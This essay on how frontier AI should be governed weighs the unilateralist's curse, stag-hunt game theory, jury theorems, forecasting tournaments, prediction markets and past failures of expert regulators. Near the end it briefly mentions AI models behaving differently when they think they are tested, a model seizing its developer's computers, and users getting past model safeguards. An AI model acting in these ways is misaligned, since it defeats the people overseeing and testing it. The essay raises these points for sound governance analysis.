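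The arithmetic also doesn't show that experts should make the decision. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a group could avoid the curse by letting its tallest member decide for everyone, since the problem comes from the number of people who can act alone. A majority vote does better. If five developers voted, and each erred independently 1% of the time, a majority would wrongly approve a dangerous model about once in 100,000 votes. Real companies would make this mistake much more often, because they share tests and all profit from releasing models. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss giving a vote to everyone the decision affects, or to everyone above some threshold of competence, but they don't settle which is best.

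Requiring too many approvals produces the opposite mistake, which is blocking safe models. If five bodies must all approve a model, and each independently rejects a safe one 5% of the time, a safe model is blocked about 23% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council as an example. This is a reason to prefer one authority, or a vote, to several agencies that each hold a veto.

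Another objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. Ellsberg's case is a good argument for protecting employees who report a danger, but a much weaker one for letting a company release a model it can't recall.

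### Weakest links

The curse applies to dangers that one careless actor can set loose, but some dangers from AI are not like that. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes several ways that separate efforts can combine into a public good, which benefits people whether or not they helped provide it. Often the efforts add up. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much of the good everyone gets. If each landowner on a low island maintains a stretch of the sea wall, for example, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, so once one laboratory has found a vaccine, it doesn't matter how far the others got.

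Hirshleifer was not writing about AI, but his three rules are a useful way to sort its risks.

| How efforts combine | Example from AI | What a central authority could add |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Several companies must keep a model that can help design pathogens away from terrorists | Minimum standards that bind every company |
| Best shot | Somebody must invent a reliable test for deception by AI models | Money for research, since one success serves everyone |
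| Sum | Thousands of firms must prevent everyday accidents by their AI agents | Penalties or liability that make most firms more careful |

The case for compulsion is strongest for problems in the first row, such as model theft, because nine careful companies can't make up for a tenth whose model is stolen. It is weaker for accidents caused by AI agents, because a careless firm adds to the total but doesn't undo the care that other firms take. For best-shot problems, where one success is enough, a power to forbid is of little use, and it could do harm if it kept promising researchers away from the models they need to study. Some problems also change rows. A safety technique only has to be invented once, but every company may have to use it to get the benefit.

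But weakest-link problems don't always need compulsion. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that people would leave the least work to others under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. A landowner who neglects his stretch of wall floods his own house. Companies that fear losing control of their models have a similar reason to be careful, but a terrorist with a stolen model or a company that doesn't believe in the danger does not.

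### The vulnerable world

One argument for a central authority is that almost anyone might become able to cause a catastrophe. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, for inventions that help, or grey, for those that do some harm. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, and an invention can't be undone once it is made.

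Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In the real world, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would commit mass destruction whatever the penalty.

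Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no global institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary enough that a few want destruction. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade.

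Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities other than easily made bombs. Technology might give states an incentive to strike first, which he thinks AI could conceivably do, or give millions of people an incentive to do small harms that add up to a catastrophe. An invention could also go wrong in a way nobody foresaw. He argues that the general remedy would be extremely effective policing combined with strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a camera and microphone while AI scans for suspicious behaviour. This would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of the world's GDP.

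Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and he doesn't claim that such surveillance and a world government would be worth having overall. He concedes that the surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure if a harmful ideology or special interest captured it.

The hypothesis gives an expert AI regulator only indirect support. It implies a need for the power to stop people, which Bostrom says a sufficiently dominant superpower could in theory provide. An agency that licenses a few large companies would be nearly useless once a dangerous model ran on every laptop. It could gain time before then, and Bostrom recommends some narrower measures for that purpose. For instance, a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine. The equivalent for AI is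 to let the public use a powerful model only on its developer's servers, the arrangement Howard feared.

### Secrets, speed and strangers

Distributed governance works better the more people know about a model's faults, but some details would help an attacker. Bostrom describes how the physicist Leo Szilard wanted his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions. Few would listen unless he explained why, but explaining would spread the dangerous idea. A small group of vetted experts can learn how a model helps someone make a pathogen and act on that knowledge without making it public. But outsiders then can't check the group's reasoning, and officials may be tempted to classify facts that are merely embarrassing.

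Speed is another reason to set up an authority in advance. Bostrom thinks that in an unlucky case, society might have only hours or days to control a vulnerability after discovering it. A standing body with emergency powers could act the same day, whereas courts mostly respond to harm that has already happened.

Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, says that capture by industry and "sclerotic process" had already weakened America's expert agencies. She would write firm deadlines into the law, with default rules that take effect if the agency misses them. A good default reduces the harm from a slow agency. Delay costs a company money if it must wait for approval, but the public bears the risk if the company may go ahead unless the agency objects.

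Perhaps the simplest argument for a central authority is that AI can harm outsiders. They have no say in which model a customer chooses, and an authority can take their side, though it may not. In 1954, American nuclear scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to explode with the force of 6 megatons of TNT. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react, and the force was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists were experts working for a central authority, and because the test was secret, the victims could not have objected beforehand.

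### What people are proposing now

Several governments now want something like the 2023 programme. Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) when it first appeared on September 21. Komaitis (2026) reports in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that more than 30 countries had signed by October, but would rather connect many national centres of expertise.

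The signatories want mandatory testing of models before release, by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help with verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. They do not propose letting this institution forbid a model.

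The United States and China did not join the call (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026). This is a serious gap because many of the companies that such rules would need to bind are in those two countries. Bostrom and colleagues had already described the general problem. Without international law, obeying national laws only moves the unilateralist's curse to the level of countries, and the most optimistic country is the most likely to let a project go ahead.

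In the United States, the argument for a new agency now rests partly on objections to improvised regulation. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, use "regulatory debt" to mean the problems that build up when a government stretches old laws to cover new technologies. One of their examples is the export controls on Anthropic's models in June. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than laws or ordinary rule-making.

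Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency. It would also promote competition and protect personal data, because frontier companies depend on markets for data and cloud computing that Congress never properly regulated. This job is much broader than licensing dangerous models, so the agency would need staff with expertise in competition as well as in threats such as pathogens.

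Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, instead proposed an industry body for AI modeled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The campaign group Better Markets finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support.

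Kornbluh lists other American proposals. Senator Mark Kelly would give technical and security agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI, much as health officials define safety levels for biology laboratories. A bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-assigned testers check models before they are released or widely used inside a company. Adam Hamilton, a senator-elect from Kansas, has proposed an agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

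A central expert authority faces two practical obstacles. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court now allows the president to fire the heads of most independent agencies at will, so a new agency could end up doing what the president wants and lose much of its advantage over presidential regulation. Expertise is also expensive, and a regulator with a budget as small as that of the government's AI testing centre is unlikely to catch 90% of the problems it looks for. Kornbluh puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, against the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

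### A stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma?

Much of the case for compulsion assumes that developers will race unless somebody stops them. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, the former Taiwanese minister, reject this in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). They think most developers would prefer to slow down and keep racing only because they don't trust the others.

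They compare the race to a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can bring down a stag, which will feed everyone for days, if all of them stay at their posts. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and goes after a hare only if he expects somebody else to leave first.

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. In each cell of this table, the first number is Company A's payoff and the second is Company B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order determines which game it is.

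| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A does better by slowing down too, since 4 is more than 3, and if B races, A does better by racing, since 2 is more than 0. The companies can therefore settle into both slowing down or both racing, and which one they reach depends on trust. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down is worth 4*q* to A, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. A should slow down only if *q* is more than two-thirds.

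The more companies there are, the harder it is for each to trust that the rest will slow down, because the chance that at least one will race is greater. Suppose there are five companies, and the slowdown fails if even one races. Each company then needs to be more than two-thirds confident that all four others will hold back. If the companies decide independently, that requires about 90% confidence in each of the others.

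Landemore and Tang's remedy is assurance, which means letting every participant see that the others are keeping their word. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access to their systems similar to what employees have. Landemore and Tang welcome this but doubt that evaluators whom the labs bring in, using thresholds the labs define, can reassure a rival company or government. They propose a global citizens' assembly as a witness that all sides could trust.

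The game would become a prisoner's dilemma if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3. Each side would then do better by racing, whatever the other did, so both would race and get 2 instead of the 4 they would get if both slowed down. If A saw B slow down, A would learn only that it could win by racing.

The game therefore depends partly on how dangerous the players think racing is. Suppose a lone winner gains 6 if all goes well and loses 10 if its model causes a disaster. If the probability of disaster is *r*, the expected payoff from racing alone is 6 − 16*r*, which is more than 4 whenever *r* is below one in eight. If one company puts the risk at 5% and a competitor puts it at 20%, the first is in a prisoner's dilemma and the second is in a stag hunt.

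The public evidence is mixed. Within hours of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for a slower pace, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to support an international slowdown. People in a stag hunt would say the same, although such statements are easy to make. But Kornbluh reports that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. He may prefer to race, or he may expect China to race anyway.

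Verification can help even in a prisoner's dilemma. If B can quickly detect that A has started racing, B can start too, and A's lead will be short. That might reduce the payoff for racing alone from 5 to below 4, which would restore the stag hunt. Assurance still requires technical experts who can recognise a hidden training run, but they don't need the power to license anyone.

A domestic authority could solve the problem more directly by fining companies that race. A fine equivalent to 3 points would make slowing down the better choice in either game, whatever the rival did. No institution can impose such a fine on both the United States and China, so assurance may be the only option between them.

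Assurance that rivals will cooperate does nothing about the unilateralist's curse. Rousseau's hunter leaves his post because he doubts the others, but a developer that trusts its rivals completely can still release a dangerous model because it sincerely believes the model is safe. Preventing this requires someone other than the developer to have the power to block the release.

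## Can many non-experts judge a technical risk?

A large group of ordinary people could hold the power to block a release, instead of specialists, if their combined judgement were about as good as a specialist's. There is an old mathematical argument that it can be, and considerable newer evidence on how well groups predict things.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote gets the right answer. His theorem assumes a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability of choosing the correct one, that probability is more than one half, and the voters' mistakes are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and in a large enough group it is almost certain to be right.

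For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. If three voters are each right 55% of the time, all three are right 16.6% of the time and exactly two are right 40.8% of the time, so the majority is right a little over 57% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001, over 99.9% of the time.

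If each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 16% of the time, and adding more voters makes this worse. The result therefore depends heavily on whether each person is more or less than 50% likely to be right. Suppose the question is whether a new AI model could help someone make a pathogen. People who know nothing about it and guess at random will do no better as a group than chance, and people whom an advertisement has reassured or a film has frightened may do worse.

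### What happens when voters share their evidence

The independence assumption is an even bigger problem. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who have heard the same witness or learned the same way of thinking will still make the same mistakes.

*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) shows how much this matters, using a model in which jurors all see the same evidence, which may be misleading, and differ only in how well they interpret it. Suppose the evidence points the right way 60% of the time, and each voter reads it correctly 75% of the time. A voter can be right by reading good evidence correctly (0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45) or by misreading misleading evidence (0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10), so each voter is right 55% of the time, as before.

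But now 101 voters give a correct majority only about 60% of the time, instead of 84%, so most of the gain from voting is gone. The majority almost always interprets the evidence correctly, but the evidence is wrong 40% of the time. A million voters would do no better, because adding voters improves the group's interpretation of the evidence without giving it any new evidence.

A public vote on an unreleased AI model would be much closer to this second case than to Condorcet's, because nearly everything outsiders know about such a model comes from its developer. A citizens' assembly that hears one set of witnesses has the same problem, as does a panel of professors who have all read the same test report. Some systems, such as Community Notes on the social network X, are designed to avoid this problem by looking for agreement among people who usually disagree, but this doesn't help if both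 sides rely on the same faulty report.

Voters also differ in ability. About 70 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time are as reliable as one expert who is right 80% of the time, so a big crowd can replace an expert if its members are independent. But adding a few weak voters to a strong group can make it less reliable. Three independent experts at 80% produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. Adding two voters at 55% lowers that to about 85%, because the weaker voters sometimes tip the vote the wrong way.

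*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result for AI forecasting programs that competed against professional human forecasters on the website Metaculus. The ten best programs, as a team, almost matched the professionals. A team of all 274 programs finished about 12 points per question behind the professionals.

One remedy is to give more accurate voters more weight. If voters are independent, the ideal weight is proportional to the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is a voter's chance of being right. An expert who is right 80% of the time would then get about seven times the weight of a voter who is right 55% of the time. Everyone still votes, but this is no longer governance without experts, and someone has to identify the more accurate voters.

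### Does diversity trump ability?

Condorcet's voters choose between two answers they are given. In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page asked instead which kind of group is best at finding an answer. Their result, usually summarised as "diversity trumps ability", is probably the most famous mathematical argument for lay decision-making. Hélène Landemore relied on it in *Democratic Reason* (2013), her book on the intelligence of crowds.

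Hong and Page ran a computer simulation in which the possible solutions to a problem were 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random score. Each problem-solver started at one point and checked the points a few fixed distances ahead, such as 2, 7 and 11 points. It moved whenever it found a higher score and stopped when it couldn't. The distances varied between solvers. In a team, each solver started where the last one had stopped, until none could find a higher score. Teams of randomly chosen solvers narrowly beat teams of the solvers that had scored best alone, because the best solvers tended to check similar distances and got stuck at the same points.

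The theorem has conditions that are roughly these:

1. No solver ever makes a solution worse.
2. No solver can find the best solution from every starting point.
3. For every solution short of the best, at least one solver can improve it.
4. One type of solver is better on average than every other type.
5. The pool of candidates is very large, and so is the team that somebody picks at random from it.

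The proof is short. A large enough pool contains many copies of the single best solver, so a team of top performers consists entirely of those copies. They all get stuck in the same places, so together they do no better than one of them would alone. The random team is large enough to contain every type of solver, so by the third condition someone in it can always improve on a solution that isn't the best.

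The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014. She argued that it was trivial beneath the notation, since it assumes that someone can always help and concludes that a team with everyone in it never gets stuck. The original statement also needed an extra assumption to be true. She thought the simulation showed the usefulness of randomness, which computer scientists already exploit when searching for solutions, and had little to do with diversity among people.

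Defenders have answered parts of this criticism. Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that a simple theorem can still be useful to political theorists if it clarifies what their argument requires. The philosopher Daniel Singer argued in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulation's results, and that picking teams at random is just one way to get it. Patrick Grim and colleagues, also in 2019, varied the problem. When the scores were completely random, being good at one problem barely predicted being good at the next, so there was no real expertise to have. But when neighbouring solutions had similar scores, as they do in many real problems, the teams of top performers could beat the random teams.

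Thompson seems right that the theorem can't do much to support a political argument. It compares a diverse team with a team of identical members, which no sensible government would appoint. A panel with a virologist, a computer security specialist and a hospital manager would be both able and diverse.

A more serious problem with applying the theorem to AI is that Hong and Page's solvers can all see the score of any solution they reach, and they agree about it. In a dispute over a new model, people disagree about the score itself. But parts of AI safety fit the theorem well. If a teenager finds a way to phrase a request that gets past a model's safeguards, anyone can type it in and see that it works. Large and varied groups should be very good at this kind of search, though their failure to find a weakness wouldn't show that none exists.

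### How well do experts predict?

The theorems don't show how good experts are. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to wonder about this in the 1980s, when highly regarded analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Over roughly two decades, Tetlock asked 284 people who made a living from commenting or advising on politics and economics to put probabilities on tens of thousands of possible events.

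*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that the average expert's forecasts were only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and less accurate than simple formulas that assumed recent trends would continue. Experts were no more accurate about their own subject than well-informed people from other fields. Those who explained everything with one big idea did worst, and television producers often liked them.

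Tetlock also tested undergraduates, who had read short briefings on the questions, and they did considerably worse than the experts. The study is therefore not proof that experts know nothing the public doesn't, though people sometimes quote it that way. His subjects were also forecasting elections and wars, so they couldn't run a test first, as a toxicologist can when examining a chemical.

Tetlock later helped run a forecasting tournament for an American intelligence research agency. Organisers kept the most accurate 2% of each year's participants and called them superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that their accuracy lasted for several years. Most had no professional background in the subjects they forecast. So people without credentials can match specialists at some kinds of prediction, though these people were selected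 for their accuracy.

### Forecasting the end of the world

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, asked superforecasters and experts to forecast the same catastrophic risks. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of forecasting by 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made others more accurate, so each group had a reason to try to persuade the other.

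The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. Debating the question barely reduced this eightfold difference.

By September 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found that both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

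| AI outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better here, but still not well. Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, as Condorcet would have expected.

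Members of the educated public who answered the same questions did far worse, with a typical score that would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. This discouraging result is about the most direct evidence available on whether ordinary people can forecast technical risks as well as specialists.

The institute found practically no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so their track records don't show whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate of the risk of extinction. The superforecasters' larger mistakes about AI are a reason to trust them less on how fast it will improve, but someone who misjudged AI's progress on a mathematics test could still be right that civilisation is hard to destroy.

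### The newer panels

Since 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel on AI about once a month, so it can track how opinions change. The panel's 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists (Murphy and colleagues). The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

In the first surveys, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. People had solved only one of these seven famous mathematical problems. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the problem on the Navier-Stokes equations. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge announced on November 20 that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved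 another, the Riemann hypothesis. That summer, top forecasters had given AI only a 5% chance of solving any Millennium problem in 2026, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

A single surprise like this proves little, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but AI has repeatedly advanced faster than forecast. In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

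This is what we would expect from Dietrich and List's model. If everyone extrapolates from the same experience of slower progress, their forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, and averaging won't help. The result also doesn't clearly favor experts over laypeople, because Murphy and colleagues found that the public expected even slower progress on most questions.

The gap between experts and superforecasters has narrowed, at least on questions about less extreme harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public said 35%. The median expert also gave a 10% chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity if it advances rapidly by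 2030, and a 2% chance if progress is slow.

Wording questions carefully is a constant problem for such surveys. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) argues that forecasting works best with clear definitions, and that writing them takes so much effort that AI is a rather bad fit. The panel ran into this problem days after giving even odds that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The US government suspended foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos, but this didn't count because both models had already been released.

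AI programs can now forecast about as well as the best humans, and they would be a cheap substitute for a crowd. However, Good Judgment, the company that employs many superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that one widely quoted comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024. Alexander also reports that the programs have underestimated AI progress too.

### Betting on it

A survey gives every answer equal weight, however little thought went into it, whereas people in a prediction market lose money if they are wrong. The basic contract pays $1 if an event happens by a certain date and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs 30 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 50% chance, she expects to make 20 cents by buying it. As traders like her buy, the price rises until others think it is too high and sell. The price is then a rough estimate of the event's probability.

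A prediction market is the closest thing to a working form of governance without experts, because traders don't need a degree and experts who keep losing run out of money like anyone else. However, people who know more will tend to win and so have more money to bet.

Crowd forecasts have a good record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Events that the crowds considered 30% likely happened about 30% of the time, and higher probabilities matched outcomes similarly well, but there were systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined hundreds of forecasters on a public leaderboard, most of them AI systems, and found none that reliably beat the market price they had been shown.

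The economist Robin Hanson wants to govern by such markets. He calls the system futarchy, and his slogan for it is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". It would work like this for a law that required licences for frontier models:

1. Voters elect representatives, who agree on a number that measures how well the country is doing. It might combine income, health and safety.
2. Somebody proposes the licensing law.
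3. Traders bet on the future value of that number in two separate markets. One market applies only if the law passes, and the other only if it fails.
4. If the price is clearly higher in the market where the law passes, it passes.
5. The exchange cancels all the bets in the other market and refunds them.
6. Years later, officials measure the number and the exchange pays the winners.

Futarchy appeals to anyone who accepts that experts have no special authority over values. The public decides what counts as a good result, and experts can influence the choice of policy only by betting on which policies will achieve it.

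But a conditional bet doesn't measure what a policy causes. Alexander gives the example of a market in which traders expect a bad economy if the Democrats win an election. The Democrats may be more likely to win because the economy is already bad. In the case of AI, suppose 20% of new models are dangerous, and a dangerous model causes a disaster half the time if its developer releases it. The developer's tests stop 90% of the dangerous models and none of the safe ones. About 2.4% of the models it releases are then dangerous, and well-informed traders would put the chance of disaster after a release at 1.2%. An official might read that as proof that releases are safe and tell the developer to stop spending money on tests, which would raise the risk from each released model to 10%.

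### Why nobody can win a bet on extinction

A market also needs someone to pay and someone to collect. A contract that pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity by 2100 would have neither when it came due. A trader who is certain of extinction still has no reason to buy it, because she will never spend the dollar. Anyone who sells it keeps the sale price and never has to pay out. So the price should stay close to zero, whether the true risk is one in a million or one in two.

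Betting on survival instead doesn't reveal the risk of extinction either. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives until 2100 is worth something only if people are still alive to collect, and the same is true of an ordinary government bond that pays $1 in 2100. Both pay the same amount in the same circumstances, so they should cost the same however high the risk is.

Some bets on AI catastrophe have paid the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 2030. Leaving interest aside, this is a good deal only for someone who thinks AI is more likely than not to end the world by then, so accepting it is some evidence of what a person believes. On a large scale, though, such a bet is a loan, and lenders would want to know whether someone who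 expects the world to end will have the money to repay them if it doesn't.

Traders can also bet on smaller disasters that an exchange would survive, such as the loss of 50 lives in the panel's question. Those bets would be useful only as far as small disasters are a guide to the largest one. If a model's first failure were to take control of its developer's computers, there might be no smaller disaster beforehand to serve as a warning.

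### Which parts of the decision suit a crowd?

A large group of non-experts can decide how much danger is worth accepting when a company wants to release a newly trained model, since specialists have no better claim to make that decision. The group can also forecast events that leave a public trace, such as next year's losses from cybercrime, and it will do best if it gives more weight to people with good forecasting records. It can also search a released model for weaknesses, because once one person finds a weakness, everyone else can easily check it.

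A large group of non-experts can't tell by voting whether a particular AI model would help someone make a pathogen. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts when an AI model would match a team of top virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. They typically expected it around 2030, but testers found that a model had already done it in early 2025. Even specialists were guessing until someone wrote hard questions and compared the model's answers with those of virologists, and a million people voting on the same question would have been guessing too.

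Other parts of the decision depend on evidence that only the developer has. Outsiders can't judge whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, or whether a thief could copy it, unless they can examine the model and the company's security. Experts without that access aren't much better placed than anyone else, so a regulator staffed by experts who rely on the developer's public statements would have few advantages over a public vote.

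A market could still help a small number of specialists assess more models. If they had time to test only one model in ten, traders could bet on what a full test of each model would find, and a lottery would then choose which ones the specialists test. The exchange would settle the bets on those models and refund the rest. Traders would have a reason to think carefully about every model because they wouldn't know which ones the lottery would pick. The lottery would also avoid the problem in the licensing example, because the choice of models wouldn't depend on how safe anyone thought they were. If the law let insiders trade, they could make money by revealing what they know. But the bets would be worth making only because specialists ran the tests that settled them.

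## How have expert bodies handled fast-moving risks?

Specialists who can examine a dangerous product have an advantage over people who can't, but they don't always use it. Japan's nuclear regulator, America's aviation and banking supervisors and Britain's pandemic advisers each contributed to a well-known failure, despite knowing far more than the public did. Two earlier groups of experts, on genetic engineering and on the ozone layer, did much better. None of these risks is quite like AI, but in every case experts had to act on incomplete evidence about something that other people controlled.

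### Warnings that led nowhere

On March 11, 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where most of the reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. The water knocked out the backup power, the cooling systems stopped, and three reactors melted down.

Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed a ten-member commission to investigate the Fukushima nuclear accident. *The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, published in 2012, concluded that the nuclear regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but never gave it specific instructions to fix it. In the 1990s another government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had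 decided that plants did not need to prepare for a long blackout, and had asked the power companies to write the justification.

The regulator also received information late. TEPCO's engineers calculated in 2008 that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres, but TEPCO did not give NISA that figure until March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

NISA had limited power to act on what it knew. Japanese law did not generally require old plants to meet new safety standards, so the agency relied heavily on persuasion. It was also part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission called NISA's relationship with TEPCO "regulatory capture".

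The Onagawa plant, which belonged to another company, was closer to the earthquake and survived a wave of about 13 metres. Decades earlier, Yanosuke Hirai, an engineer at that company, had insisted on building it almost 15 metres above the sea. The government had approved both sites, so the difference came from expertise inside one of the companies.

Few of the commission's members were technical specialists. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they included a seismologist, a chemist and two doctors, along with lawyers, a diplomat, a journalist and a local resident, and they held 900 hours of hearings. A mixed group with parliament's authority could evidently work out how an expert body had failed, although it did so after the accident, when everyone knew which documents to ask for.

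Japan replaced NISA, its nuclear regulator, with a more independent agency that can apply new standards to old plants. Habits beyond the regulator were harder to change. In the International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), the investigators criticize Japan's response to Covid-19 for, among other things, a bureaucracy that couldn't switch quickly to emergency mode and an aversion to thinking in probabilities.

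American bank supervisors gave far more warnings than NISA, but they still acted too late. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mostly from technology and life-science companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about 20% less once new bonds pay 4%. A bank gets its money back if it holds the bond for the full ten years, but it has to sell at a loss if too many customers withdraw their deposits before then. Most of SVB's deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

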